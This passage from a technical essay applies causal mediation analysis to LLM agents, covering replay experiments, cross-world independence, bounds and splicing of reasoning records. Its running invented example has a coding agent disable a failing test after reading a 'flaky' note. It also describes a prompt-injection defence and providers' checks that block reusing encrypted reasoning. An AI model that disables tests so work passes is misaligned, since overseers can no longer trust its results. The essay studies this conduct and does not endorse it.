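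The result also does not link the carried names to bridge documents in particular. At a stricter threshold of 1.6, entities in bridge documents reached the next query 3.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% for entities in documents that were useless by both measures. Among entities that distinguished supporting documents from others, the rate was 5.1% for bridge documents and 6.2% for documents that were useful by both measures. The order was reversed in a smaller pilot, and the researchers call the comparison inconclusive.

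*Bridge Evidence* provides good evidence that a document's retrieval score alone is a poor predictor of what happens when the document is missing from this agent's run. The paper doesn't show how many documents the agent needed, or how much of their influence passed through its searches.

### Keeping the agent's later steps

If the experimenter deletes the item but keeps the agent's later steps, the comparison shows whether the item still affects the agent given those steps. In the flaky test example, this depends on whether the log contains a "flaky" entry.

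In the invented example, an auditor who averaged the result over many logs from runs with the note would get 0.304, the total direct effect. For a real agent, whether the average equals the total direct effect depends on the untestable assumption behind the mediation formula.

*Plans Fade Fast* uses this design, which it calls replay pairing, to track a plan's influence. An agent built on Llama-3.1-70B worked in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, and was asked near the start to write a step-by-step plan. The researchers replayed two histories, one with the request for a plan and the agent's reply, and one without either.

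Before each action, the researchers compared the model's hidden states (the lists of numbers it computes as it processes its context) under the two histories. They used cosine distance, which is zero when two lists, treated as vectors, point in the same direction. Over 80 tasks, the average distance fell from 0.453 at the first action after the plan to 0.110 at the second. In a smaller Llama model, it fell from 0.382 to 0.068.

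The two measurements cover different things, so the drop between them does not establish that the plan loses three quarters of its influence after a single action. At the first action, the agent has taken no steps since writing the plan, so the comparison includes the plan's whole influence on the hidden states at that moment. At the second action, both histories contain a thought and an action that the agent produced with the plan in view. If the plan was to heat a mug and the agent's first thought was that it must find the mug and heat it, the history without the plan now contains that thought too. The distance may have fallen because the model no longer draws on the plan, or because the agent's own words now supply the same information in both histories.

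The researchers recognise this and don't claim that the model forgets the plan. In a test with a reasoning model, where the problem is worse, they removed all of the agent's earlier reasoning blocks, but only from the history without the plan. The two histories should be equivalent before the plan appears, and in the standard procedure the distance at that stage was below 10<sup>−8</sup>. With the reasoning removed from one history, it was 0.0199 at the same stage, so the edit itself had changed the model's state.

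Removing the reasoning from both histories avoids that error, but the researchers have only five such pairs and draw no conclusions from them. They also discarded an older set of HotpotQA runs because the software had copied the plan into the history that was supposed to lack it.

The measurement also differs from a controlled direct effect on the action. A distance between hidden states shows that the model's computation differs, but different states can lead to the same action. The distance has no sign, so it can't show whether the plan makes a given action more or less likely. The researchers ran the model on the history without the plan and discarded its output. If they had sampled several actions from each history and compared how often each action occurred, they would have estimated the controlled direct effect.

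Deleting the plan also shortens the history and moves everything after the plan earlier. Some of the distance may come from those changes. To check, the researchers suggest replacing the plan with filler of the same length or with a shuffled plan.

A separate test in the same study changed the context and let the agent finish the task. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs. That fell to 22.0% when the software kept only the system prompt and the four most recent messages, and to 20.7% when it also kept the plan. The drop is a total effect of losing much of the history, including the agent's earlier observations. The conditions also differed in other ways, such as the amount of text they allowed, so the researchers don't attribute the loss to any one part. Even so, the small distance at the second action does not justify deleting old context.

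### Changing the context at one decision

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Skill Evolution*, replay only a single decision. They want to improve the software that chooses what a model sees during a long task. A task may fail because the software dropped a necessary fact or buried it in irrelevant text, or because the model reasoned badly. If they can't tell which from the logs, they keep the run fixed up to one decision and edit the model's context at that point. They then sample several next actions from the original context and several from the edited one.

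They don't rerun the whole task because that takes a lot of compute, and because later steps may diverge for reasons unrelated to the edit. Sampling the next action repeatedly from both contexts also provides the control that *Bridge Evidence* lacks, since they can measure how much the next action varies when the context stays the same.

The meaning of the result depends on which decision the experimenter chooses. If the item has just arrived, it has not yet influenced any steps, so its total and direct effects on the next output are the same. In the running example, removing the note just before the agent decides whether to write "flaky" lowers the chance that it does from 0.7 to 0.1. This is the note's effect on one of the agent's steps. To get its indirect effect on the final action, the experimenter must also measure the effect of writing "flaky" on that action and multiply the two effects,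 as in the modified product method.

If the experimenter instead removes the note just before the agent decides whether to disable the test, the earlier steps stay the same, and comparing the agent's decision with and without the note gives the controlled direct effect.

A better choice at one decision may not lead to a better outcome, because the agent could have recovered from the worse choice or may fail later for another reason. Li and colleagues therefore tested their revised context rules on complete tasks. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the agent solved 64.6% of the 113 software-engineering problems in DeepSWE before the revisions, 69.0% after one round and 71.7% after a second. With GPT-5.6-Luna, the share fell from 13.3% to 11.5% after the first round, then rose above 13.3% after the second. The revisions also drew on evidence other than the replays, so these results don't test the replay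 method alone. The drop after the first round does show that changes chosen by examining individual decisions can lower the success rate on whole tasks.

### Crossing two inputs

*AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes software that protects agents against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in content the agent will read. When a tool returns new content, the software replays the agent's next decision under four conditions, combining either the user's real request or a neutral probe with either the content as returned or a cleaned copy. The software doesn't carry out any actions the agent proposes in these replays.

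In the February 2026 version, each proposed action gets a severity score of 0, 1 or 2, and the researchers define three quantities from the average scores. Here "orig" is the original condition, "mask" is the condition with the probe, and "san" marks the cleaned content:

ACE = orig − mask

DE = orig<sub>san</sub> − mask<sub>san</sub>

IE = mask − mask<sub>san</sub>

ACE is meant to be the effect of the user's request, and DE and IE its direct and indirect parts. The researchers state that ACE = DE + IE, apart from errors due to the limited number of replays. But this isn't true in general. Suppose the agent proposes a severe action whenever the content is as returned and a harmless one whenever the content is clean, and the request makes no difference:

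| | Content as returned | Cleaned content |
|---|---|---|
| Real request | 2 | 0 |
| Neutral probe | 2 | 0 |

ACE is then 2 − 2 = 0. DE is 0 − 0 = 0 and IE is 2 − 0 = 2, so their sum is 2. The agent in this example is deterministic, so more replays would not remove the difference between ACE and the sum.

Writing out the definitions shows when the claim would hold. The two sides are equal only if

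orig − orig<sub>san</sub> = 2 × (mask − mask<sub>san</sub>)

Cleaning the content would have to make exactly twice as much difference with the real request as with the probe, and there is no reason to expect this. If the two inputs don't interact, cleaning makes the same difference with either request, so ACE equals DE and the sum is too large by IE.

The same replays give a correct identity, ACE + IE = orig − mask<sub>san</sub>, where the right-hand side is the effect of changing both the request and the content. ACE is the effect of changing the request (orig − mask), and IE is the effect of then changing the content (mask − mask<sub>san</sub>).

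The problem is that the experiment has two causes and no mediator. In an ordinary run, a user's request affects which tools the agent calls and therefore what content comes back, so the request can affect the next action indirectly. In the replays, the software supplies saved content, either as returned or cleaned, and replacing the request with the probe cannot change it. The request therefore has no indirect effect for the replays to measure. "IE" is the effect of the content when the probe is in place, and "DE" is the effect of the request when the content is clean. Both are controlled effects, each measured with the other input fixed.

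To measure an indirect effect of the request, the researchers would have to let the agent gather new content under the probe and then place that content in a context with the real request. This splice would raise the usual difficulties of combining steps from one run with the context of another.

Their defence needs to establish whether the agent would still propose an action if the user's request stayed the same and the content were clean, which doesn't require an indirect effect. The difference orig − orig<sub>san</sub>, a controlled effect of the content, addresses this. It was optional in the February version. In the October 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues made it the main signal for judging the action at hand and replaced severity scores with a check on whether the same proposed action reappears. They also renamed their quantities "replay-based attribution scores" and no longer call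 them direct and indirect effects or present them as parts of a sum. The reported settings in both versions use one replay per condition, so an individual score may reflect a chance difference between two runs.

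## Why natural effects rest on an assumption no experiment can test

The natural direct effect of the flaky-test note depends on E[Y(1, M(0))], for which the mediation formula gives 0.17. Even with unlimited runs, the experiments that supply the formula's inputs are compatible with any value from 0 to 0.20, so narrowing that range to 0.17 requires an assumption.

### What the experiments leave open

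The argument has four premises:

1. Y(1, M(0)) combines two facts about the same run: which steps the agent would take without the note, and what it would do after those steps with the note present.
2. A run either has the note or lacks it, so nobody observes both facts about one run.
3. Experiments therefore give the distribution of M(0) from some runs and the distribution of Y(1, m) from others. They never give the joint distribution, which says how often each combination occurs in the same run.
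4. The average of Y(1, M(0)) depends on the joint distribution.

It follows that the average needs either the joint distribution or an assumption that replaces it.

In 1,000 runs of the invented agent without the note, it would write "flaky" in 100. In the same 1,000 runs, it would disable the test in 800 with both the note and a "flaky" entry, and in 100 with the note but no "flaky" entry. Experiments can establish these totals, but not how the three groups of runs overlap. The table gives three possible overlaps.

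| How the facts combine | Of the 100 runs, how many disable the test given the note and a "flaky" entry | Of the 900 runs, how many disable it given the note alone | E[Y(1, M(0))] |
|---|---|---|---|
| No relationship | 80 | 90 | 0.170 |
| Overlap that gives the highest average | 100 | 100 | 0.200 |
| Overlap that gives the lowest average | 0 | 0 | 0.000 |

Any experiment that sets the note, the entry or both would give the same results in all three cases. No amount of data on the note, the entry and the action can rule out even the lowest average, which is far-fetched because it requires 100 runs in which a "flaky" entry stops the agent from disabling the test.

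Observing the same individual twice would get around the second premise. Robins, Richardson and Shpitser (2020), in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis*, describe leaving a subject untreated, recording the mediator, and then treating the same subject with the mediator set to the recorded value. This works only if the subject returns completely to the original state in between, which patients rarely do. Pearl likewise notes that there is no way to rerun history. An agent is software and easier to reset than a patient, so running it twice may supply some of the missing knowledge.

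### Deriving the mediation formula

The derivation takes three steps, and only one of them crosses between worlds. Each run has exactly one value of M(0), so the chance of a disabled test is a sum over the possible steps:

P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = Σ<sub>m</sub> P(Y(1, m) = 1 and M(0) = m)

This is ordinary probability, but each term is a joint probability that no experiment can measure. **Cross-world independence enters here.** It states that Y(1, m) is statistically independent of M(0), and the probability that two independent events both happen is the product of their separate probabilities:

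Σ<sub>m</sub> P(Y(1, m) = 1) × P(M(0) = m)

An experimenter can measure both factors in separate experiments. The last step replaces the potential outcomes with frequencies from a trial in which only the note was randomised:

Σ<sub>m</sub> P(Y = 1 | A = 1, M = m) × P(M = m | A = 0)

For an action with more than two values, averages replace probabilities, which gives E[Y(1, M(0))] = Σ<sub>m</sub> E[Y | A = 1, M = m] × P(M = m | A = 0). Steen and Vansteelandt report that Pearl saw cross-world independence as the assumption needed to combine the results of separate randomised experiments.

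When the mediator has only two values, a little algebra gives the error that results if the assumption is false:

true average − formula = Cov(M(0), Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0))

Cov stands for covariance, which is zero when two quantities do not tend to rise and fall together. Y(1, 1) − Y(1, 0) is how much a "flaky" entry would change the action in a given run that has the note. The formula is therefore correct if the entry would change the action by the same amount, on average, in runs that would write "flaky" unprompted as in other runs. In the table above, the covariance is 0.03 for the highest average and −0.17 for the lowest.

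The problem went unnoticed in path analysis because the mediator has the same effect in every individual in linear equations without interaction, so the covariance is zero whatever the joint distribution.

In *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis*, Andrews and Didelez (2020) emphasise that cross-world independence is sufficient for the formula but not necessary. Robins and Greenland showed that the natural effects can also be calculated if each individual's direct effect is the same at every level of the mediator. The note doesn't meet this condition, because its two controlled direct effects differ. Petersen and colleagues proposed a weaker substitute, which requires the average direct effect at steps m to be the same among runs that would have taken those steps without the note as among all runs. This condition still links M(0) to Y(1, m),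 so no experiment can check it either.

### The ordinary assumptions

The other assumptions behind the formula are common in causal research. The table shows which ones an experimenter can guarantee by randomly choosing which runs get the note.

| Assumption | What it means for the note | Does randomising the note secure it? |
|---|---|---|
| No common causes of the item and what follows: A is independent of M(a) and of Y(a, m) | Nothing about a run affects both whether its file contains the note and how the run goes | Yes |
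| No common causes of the steps and the action: Y(a, m) is independent of M(a) among runs with A = a | Among runs with the note, those that write "flaky" were not already more inclined to disable the test | No |
| Consistency | A run that has the note and writes "flaky" ends as it would if an experimenter had set both | No |
| Positivity | Any steps that can occur without the note can also occur with it | No |
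| Cross-world independence: Y(1, m) is independent of M(0) | What a run would write without the note is unrelated to how it would act with the note | No |

Randomising the note doesn't rule out common causes of the steps and the action, but experimenters can look for them with a larger experiment. Robins and colleagues describe a four-arm trial that randomises both the treatment and the mediator. For the agent, an experimenter would insert "flaky" entries into some runs and compare how often the agent disables tests in those runs with how often it does so after writing the entry itself. If the rates differed, either there would be a hidden common cause or inserted entries would affect the agent differently from its own. Positivity is easier to examine, because logs show which steps occur under each condition.

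*Challenges in Statistics* (2025) describes cross-world independence as qualitatively different from the other assumptions because it concerns potential outcomes under different treatments. The four-arm trial can't test it because, as Miles (2022) explains in *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects*, setting the mediator at random hides the treatment's effect on it. If the experimenter chooses the agent's notebook entry, nobody sees what the agent would have written.

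### Two causal models behind one diagram

Researchers disagree about whether drawing the diagram A → M → Y, with a further arrow from A to Y, already commits them to cross-world independence. Under Pearl's reading, it does. He treats each arrow diagram as a set of structural equations:

M = f<sub>M</sub>(A, ε<sub>M</sub>)

Y = f<sub>Y</sub>(A, M, ε<sub>Y</sub>)

Each error term ε stands for everything else that makes individuals differ at that point. If the diagram shows no other common causes, Pearl assumes the errors are independent of each other. Setting the item to 0 gives M(0) = f<sub>M</sub>(0, ε<sub>M</sub>), which varies only with ε<sub>M</sub>. Setting the item to 1 and the steps to m gives Y(1, m) = f<sub>Y</sub>(1, m, ε<sub>Y</sub>), which varies only with ε<sub>Y</sub>. Since the errors are independent, so are M(0) and Y(1, m), and the mediation formula follows.

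Robins introduced a weaker model in 1986, called the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph". It includes the same potential outcomes but assumes independence only between those that share a value of A. Robins and Richardson (2010) compare the two models for a diagram of this shape in *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects*. Under both models, Y(1, m) is independent of M(1) among treated individuals, and Y(0, m) is independent of M(0) among untreated ones. Only Pearl's model also makes Y(1, m) independent of M(0). Researchers call Robins's model a single-world model because it omits this last assumption, which combines two values of A.

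Assuming independent errors is much stronger than assuming strong ignorability (a standard assumption of no unmeasured confounding). *Causal Inference* (2025) compares the models by counting the free parameters in the joint distribution of all the potential outcomes. For three two-valued variables, strong ignorability leaves 121 free parameters, while independent errors leave 19: one for the first variable, three for the two versions of the second, and fifteen for the four versions of the third.

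Robins and colleagues conclude from this that the claim "this diagram is the true causal graph" is neither true nor false until the speaker says which model the diagram represents. Two researchers using different models can agree on every arrow and on the result of every possible experiment, yet one will calculate a natural direct effect and the other will say that the data don't determine it.

### Hidden causes that act across worlds

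Many researchers check cross-world independence by looking for a recanting witness, a variable that the treatment affects and that affects both the mediator and the outcome. For an agent, an early step can be such a variable. Andrews and Didelez argue that this check is enough only for someone who already assumes independent errors. They construct a case in which there is no recanting witness and cross-world independence still fails.

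Their example concerns knee replacement surgery in people over 50. The mediator is whether a patient walks at a normal speed (above 0.8 metres per second), and the outcome is quality of life. They suppose that some patients carry a genetic marker that damages the knee joint and slows walking, but only in patients who don't have surgery, because it can't harm an artificial joint. In patients who do have surgery, the marker makes surgical scars more likely, which lowers quality of life.

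Within either group, the marker causes no confounding. Among operated patients it doesn't affect walking speed, and among the others it affects quality of life only through walking speed. All the single-world assumptions hold, so a trial would correctly estimate the effects of surgery on walking speed and of walking speed on quality of life. But the patients who would walk slowly without surgery are also more likely to suffer from scarring with it. M(0) and Y(1, m) both depend on the marker, so they aren't independent.

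The marker is hypothetical, although studies have found genetic components in both walking speed and scarring. The example also requires that scars never slow a patient's walking. If they did, scarring would be a common cause affected by the treatment, and the usual check would reveal the problem.

Robins and colleagues offer a hypothetical case that needs no unusual biology, partly to answer the claim that realistic examples are hard to imagine. Some villagers are in a trial that randomly assigns ivermectin, a drug for river blindness, while others choose for themselves whether to take it. The trial also has a clinic that treats a harmful side effect of the drug. Villagers differ in how willing they are to accept medical treatment. Outside the trial, where there is no clinic, this willingness affects who takes the drug. Inside the trial, where the drug is assigned at random, it affects who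 uses the clinic instead. If being in the trial is the exposure and the drug is the mediator, willingness affects M(0) and Y(1, m), but it never affects both the mediator and the outcome in the same world. An analyst who didn't know about the clinic could run the full four-arm trial and find no sign of confounding.

When the note is absent, an equivalent hidden factor would influence whether the coding agent writes "flaky" but not whether it disables the test. The reverse would be true when the note is present.

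To measure the error this causes, Andrews and Didelez simulated the knee example with 327,680 combinations of parameter values, chosen to be clinically plausible. They compared the true natural effects with the results of the mediation formula. When quality of life was a yes-or-no outcome, the formula was wrong by at most 0.04, but in one of the worst cases it missed almost 70% of the direct effect, giving −0.017 when the true value was −0.055. When quality of life was a continuous score, the errors reached 3.3 points, about three times the standard deviation of the score's random variation.

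The largest errors occurred when the marker strongly changed how much walking speed mattered after surgery. This fits the covariance expression, which gives an error only if patients with different values of M(0) also differ in how strongly the mediator affects them. When the outcome was continuous and the mediator affected all patients equally, the formula was exactly right despite the marker.

The simulation covers only one way of violating the assumption, so errors from other violations could be larger. Andrews and Didelez report an error of 0.18 in the text for parameter values they considered implausible for knee surgery, although their summary table lists 0.10.

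### Whether to accept the assumption

Pearl grants that the assumptions behind natural effects are untestable, but argues that a researcher can still have good reasons to believe them. He calls them "conceptually meaningful" and not very different from the no-common-cause assumptions that researchers routinely make. Someone who understands how the mediator and the outcome arise can list the factors that influence each and judge whether any influence both. If none does, cross-world independence follows.

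Robins and Richardson identify a philosophical position that supports this defence. It holds that any dependence between the potential outcomes of different variables must come from a common cause, which belongs in the diagram. On this view, the diagram in the knee surgery example is incomplete because it omits the genetic marker, which influences both walking speed and quality of life. A researcher who knew about the marker would have drawn it and would not have used the simple formula. Robins and colleagues accept that the errors can be independent in the river blindness example once the diagram includes villagers' willingness to accept treatment.

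A four-arm trial can, at least in principle, detect an ordinary omitted common cause. But Robins and Richardson give a case in which a researcher who wrongly assumes independent errors gets the direct effect wrong, and no experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome could reveal the mistake. Strict critics conclude that a theory that makes predictions no experiment can refute isn't scientific.

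Robins and Richardson don't endorse that conclusion outright. Many experiments that could test an ordinary causal claim are unethical or impractical. The experiments researchers do run may involve a different population, and they rely on the untestable assumption that the intervention changed only what it was meant to change. For these reasons, many philosophers of science reject a sharp line between testable and untestable causal claims.

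These points have less force for agents than for patients. An experimenter can easily insert a notebook entry into thousands of runs, which makes it practical to test the single-world assumptions, but not cross-world independence. Even so, Robins and colleagues acknowledge that a successful four-arm trial would almost certainly make a Bayesian more confident in cross-world independence, though they use the river blindness case to warn that such a trial can't replace careful thought about how the data arose.

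Researchers use natural effects despite the controversy over the cross-world condition. In 2026, Nabi and Benkeser still called it the most controversial of the assumptions they reviewed. *Evaluating causal indirect effects when mediators are left-censored by assay limit* (2026) describes it as the hardest to justify, but estimates natural effects because they are so widely used, and treats them as descriptions rather than guides to policy.

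### Replacing the assumption with a range

Researchers who reject cross-world independence can still calculate bounds on natural effects, which are the lowest and highest values that fit the data and the remaining assumptions. The calculation uses a rule about overlaps that the mathematician Maurice Fréchet studied. If 90% of runs have one feature and 80% have another, at least 70% must have both, and at most 80% can. In general, the probability that two events both occur is at least the larger of 0 and P(first) + P(second) − 1, and at most the smaller of the two probabilities.

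Applying this rule to each joint probability in the derivation gives a range for E[Y(1, M(0))]. For the note, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2. The same method gives a range of 0.10 to 0.42 for E[Y(0, M(1))]. Combining these ranges with the known averages of 0.59 and 0.058 gives bounds on all four natural effects.

| Effect of the note | With cross-world independence | Without it |
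|---|---|---|
| Pure direct | 0.112 | −0.058 to 0.142 |
| Total indirect | 0.420 | 0.390 to 0.590 |
| Total direct | 0.304 | 0.170 to 0.490 |
| Pure indirect | 0.228 | 0.042 to 0.362 |

Some conclusions hold without the assumption. The total indirect effect is at least 0.39, so most of the note's effect would disappear if the note could no longer change the agent's steps. But the pure direct effect could be positive, zero or negative. These ranges are not confidence intervals, and more runs would not narrow them.

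Additional assumptions can narrow the bounds. Suppose that a "flaky" entry never stops a run from disabling a test. Then E[Y(1, M(0))] is at least 0.10, the rate with the note and no entry, and the pure direct effect lies between 0.042 and 0.142. Experiments could refute this assumption about individual runs but not fully confirm it.

*Bounds for causal mediation effects* (Breum, Didelez and colleagues, 2025) uses Fréchet's rule to derive the same bounds that Robins and Richardson had found by another method. Robins and colleagues say the bounds are sharp, meaning that the data allow values right up to both limits, but Breum and colleagues say they might not be, because adding the limits of separate terms can produce too wide a range. In the note example, the bounds on the pure direct and total indirect effects are sharp, because the two extreme overlaps among the 1,000 runs reach 0 and 0.20.

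Bounds also exist for studies where hidden common causes may link the mediator and the outcome within a single world. Breum and colleagues consider a trial that randomly assigned infants to eat or avoid peanuts. Among 530 infants, 13.7% of those who avoided peanuts developed an allergy, compared with 1.9% of those who ate them. The mediation formula attributes 6.6 points of this 11.8-point difference to routes other than a measured change in antibodies. But the trial didn't randomise antibody levels, so that figure depends on there being no hidden common causes of antibody levels and allergy, as well as on cross-world independence. Bounds that assume only a randomised treatment require neither condition. Breum and colleagues prove that, with a single two-valued mediator, these bounds are never narrower than those that drop only cross-world independence.

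Even the narrower kind of bounds can be very wide. Andrews and Didelez calculated bounds of −0.424 and 0.566 in the simulated case where the true direct effect was −0.055. They still recommend reporting bounds, because a wide range shows how much a precise estimate depends on the assumption.

The bounds are even wider when the mediator is an agent's complete record of steps. Suppose that without the note, the agent produces one of 1,000 equally likely records, and that with the note present, each of them leads to a disabled test 17% of the time. The formula again gives 0.17. But under Fréchet's rule, each record can contribute anything from 0 to 0.001, so the total can be anything from 0 to 1. Real records are far more varied, so each is even less likely. Without further knowledge of how the agent produces its steps and its action, experiments on complete records barely narrow the possible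 size of the natural effects.

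## What knowing the sampler settles for a complete record of steps

Unlike medical researchers studying patients, the developers of an agent can read the program that produces its behaviour, including the part that draws each token at random. If M is the complete record of everything between the item and the action, that program can make cross-world independence true by design, and experimenters can then estimate the natural effects by splicing. The argument is strong, but it holds only if the record is complete, the splice reproduces what the model would have read, and the agent's surroundings stay the same.

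### Independence by construction

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, write the generation of text as a causal model with two equations:

D<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>D</sub>(S<sub>i−1</sub>)

T<sub>i</sub> = f<sub>T</sub>(D<sub>i</sub>, U<sub>i</sub>)

S<sub>i−1</sub> is the prompt and all the tokens so far, D<sub>i</sub> is the probability distribution that the network computes from them, and T<sub>i</sub> is the next token. U<sub>i</sub> is the noise that the sampler uses to choose that token. The noise terms are independent of each other and of the prompt. Chatzi and colleagues call language models stateless because only the text carries over from one token to the next.

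Take an agent that only reasons and calls no tools. Whether it writes a particular record m of n tokens without the note depends on the note-free context and on U<sub>1</sub> to U<sub>n</sub>. What it would do after the same record with the note present depends on the new context and on the noise from U<sub>n+1</sub> onwards. The two events share no noise, so

P(Y(1, m) = 1 and M(0) = m) = P(Y(1, m) = 1) × P(M(0) = m)

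This is the one step in deriving the mediation formula that no experiment could justify, but here it follows from how the program draws tokens. The note may change every probability the model computes, but the noise behind the action stays independent of the noise behind the steps. For this agent, the error terms in Pearl's equations are the numbers returned by the random number generator.

The result holds only for averages. Chatzi and colleagues point out that sampling mechanisms with identical token probabilities can still differ in what a particular run would have produced after a change. The average of Y(1, M(0)) doesn't depend on which of these mechanisms the software uses, because both factors on the right-hand side are ordinary probabilities.

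To estimate that average, an experimenter runs the agent without the item, stops it just before the action and saves the record. The experimenter then places the record in the context with the item, lets the agent act, and repeats the procedure with a new record each time. Every record turns up as often as the item-free agent produces it, so nobody has to estimate how likely any of them is. For a true average of 0.17, a thousand such splices would give an estimate with a standard error of about 0.012. (Some of these records may be ones the agent would hardly ever write with the item in view, which is a separate difficulty.)

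Each record has to go back into the context it came from, apart from the item. Suppose the invented agent works on two projects equally often:

| | Writes "flaky" without the note | Disables the test given the note and the entry | Disables the test given the note alone | E[Y(1, M(0))] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.28 |
| Project 2 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Average | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.19 |

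The mediation formula gives 0.17 from the familiar averages in the last row. The true value is 0.19, and the two differ because the project influences both what the agent writes and how it acts. Splicing within each project gives 0.19, but shuffling the records between projects gives 0.17.

### Reading the code

Nobody could learn from watching the agent that the noise terms are independent. A program could draw two random numbers between 0 and 1 at the start of each run, R<sub>1</sub> and R<sub>2</sub>, and make an event with probability p happen if its number is below p. Without the note, it would use R<sub>1</sub> to decide whether the agent writes "flaky" and R<sub>2</sub> to decide whether the agent disables the test. With the note, it would use R<sub>2</sub> for the first decision and R<sub>1</sub> for the second.

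Every run uses two independent numbers, so all the rates in the invented example stay the same, and even an experiment that sets both the note and the entry shows nothing unusual. But M(0) and Y(1, m) now both depend on R<sub>1</sub>. When R<sub>1</sub> is below 0.1, the agent would write "flaky" without the note, and would disable the test given the note and that entry. When R<sub>1</sub> is 0.1 or higher, it wouldn't write "flaky" without the note, and wouldn't disable the test given the note but not that entry. The true average of Y(1, M(0)) is therefore 0.10. Splicing still gives 0.17, because the agent draws new numbers after the splice.

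A programmer would notice the swap immediately. Replaying runs with the same random numbers would also reveal it, but that requires control of the sampler. It is hard to think of a reason to write such a program, so the assumption of independent errors is much easier to believe for a sampler than for a human body. Epidemiologists have to justify that assumption from knowledge of biology, while for an agent the source code can justify it. An outside auditor of a commercial model can't read that code, however, and has to rely on what the provider discloses.

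### Reasoning that the experimenter can't move

A complete record contains everything the model reads when it acts. It can leave out text that the software has removed from the context, because that text affects the action only through what remains. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*, a guide to the company's open-weight model, tells developers to keep the model's reasoning while the model is calling tools and to drop it after the final answer. An experimenter who follows the guide can save exactly what the model sees.

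Commercial services make this harder. OpenAI doesn't show developers the raw reasoning of its hosted models, only a summary if they ask for one. Since GPT-5.6, its models also read the available reasoning from earlier turns by default. According to Anthropic's *Thinking*, a page of its developer documentation, the reasoning text that Claude returns is always a summary by a different model, and many recent models return no reasoning text by default. Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement, with optional summaries.

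Suppose the coding agent's conclusion that the test is flaky appears only in its hidden reasoning, and its visible steps are the same with and without the note. An experimenter who splices in the visible steps would then build the same context whichever kind of run they came from. The estimated total indirect effect would be zero instead of 0.42, and the entire effect through the hidden reasoning would be counted as direct. Pasting in a summary of the reasoning doesn't solve this, because the agent never read the summary.

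In principle, experimenters can move reasoning from one run to another without being able to read it. OpenAI and Anthropic can both return reasoning in encrypted form for the developer to send back with the next request, so an experimenter could send reasoning from a run without the note together with a context that contains the note. Both companies now block this on their newest models. Anthropic's developer guide *Preserved thinking* explains that the service checks whether the system prompt, tools and earlier messages still match those that produced each block of reasoning, and rejects the request if they don't. Developers can choose to have the affected blocks removed instead, but the run then no longer tests the full record, even though it finishes normally.

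Anthropic introduced the check to hinder distillation, the unauthorised use of a model's output to train another model. A user could get Claude to print the reasoning in an encrypted block by editing the conversation before it. On Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, the check covers every account. On Claude Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it covers only accounts created since 31 August 2026, so access to the experiment can depend on when the account was created.

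From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI removes reasoning if the developer inserts or edits anything before it, but deleting whole items from the conversation doesn't by itself trigger the removal. If the note is a separate message, an experimenter may therefore be able to delete it and keep the reasoning that the agent wrote with the note in view. They could then estimate E[Y(0, M(1))], and with it the pure indirect and total direct effects. The other decomposition needs E[Y(1, M(0))], which requires inserting the note before existing reasoning, and OpenAI would then remove that reasoning. Adding the note after the reasoning avoids the removal, but the agent then reads the note at a different point.

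Anthropic's check is stricter and also fails when a developer deletes an earlier message. It allows Anthropic's server-side tool to clear old tool results, but that tool follows general rules and could remove other results along with the note.

Researchers outside these companies can avoid such restrictions by using an open-weight model, whose full context they control. They would need separate evidence that the note's influence divides into direct and indirect effects in the same way for a hosted model.

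### Tokens, cached states and server load

A complete transcript may still not reproduce the model's exact input, because the model processes tokens, and the same text can be divided into tokens in different ways. An agent might generate "flaky" as the two tokens "fl" and "aky", but if the experimenter saves the text and sends it back, the software may encode the word as a single token. The model then computes its probabilities from a slightly different sequence. Saving the tokens and sending those back avoids this, unless the service accepts only text. Anthropic also rejects requests that supply the beginning of a recent Claude model's reply, so an experimenter can't stop one of these models halfway through a message and splice there.

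The numbers that a model computes for each token depend on all the tokens before it, and the software caches them to avoid repeating the work. In an ordinary run, caching doesn't affect the argument because the stored numbers follow from the text. If an experimenter edits the text but keeps the old numbers, they no longer follow from it, which raises a question about what the experiment means.

Suppose the agent writes its steps with the note present and the experimenter then deletes the note. If the software recomputes everything, the model reads those steps in a context without the note. If the software reuses the stored numbers for the steps, those numbers can still carry information about the note to the action. Now suppose the experimenter instead adds the note to a run written without it. Recomputing lets the note change how the model represents its earlier steps, while reusing the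 stored numbers prevents this. Such a change counts as part of the direct effect because the text of the steps stays the same.

Both experiments are legitimate, but they have different mediators. The mediator is the text of the steps if the model recomputes them, and the text plus the model's internal states if it reuses the cache. Only recomputing is possible on the service behind Codex and, according to Anthropic's *Cache diagnostics*, on Anthropic's, because neither service can reuse cached work that comes after an edit to the context. Researchers who run their own model can use either method and should report which they used.

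A useful control is to splice a record back into a copy of its own context. For the invented agent, this should lead to a disabled test in 5.8% of runs without the note and 59% of runs with it. If the rates differ from those of uninterrupted runs by more than chance would explain, the splice itself is changing the agent's behaviour. This control can detect problems with tokens or missing reasoning, but it doesn't test cross-world independence because it never combines two conditions.

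Numerical variation between servers matters only if it persists across tokens. As Hydari and Iqbal explain, the mix of requests that a server handles together can slightly shift a model's scores. If these shifts are independent from one token to the next, they act as extra noise and the argument still holds. But if a busy server shifts the scores in the same direction for an entire run, the load affects both the steps and the action, much as the project did in the earlier table. If an experimenter then collects the records when the server is quiet and splices them when it is busy, the action is no longer produced under the same load as the steps. The resulting error is probably small because the shifts are small, although a small shift can change a close choice between tokens, and an agent's later steps may then diverge. Alternating the different kinds of run on the same server reduces this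 problem and limits the effect of any update the provider makes to the model during the study.

### Tool results and the stock example

The sampler produces the agent's words, but tool results come from files, databases and websites. Knowing the sampler says nothing about how those behave.

This is a problem when Y is an outcome in the environment, such as whether an order succeeds, or when the agent makes further tool calls between the splice and the action. It isn't a problem when Y is the agent's next output, because the state of a database can affect that output only through the context, and the spliced record includes every tool result the agent received.

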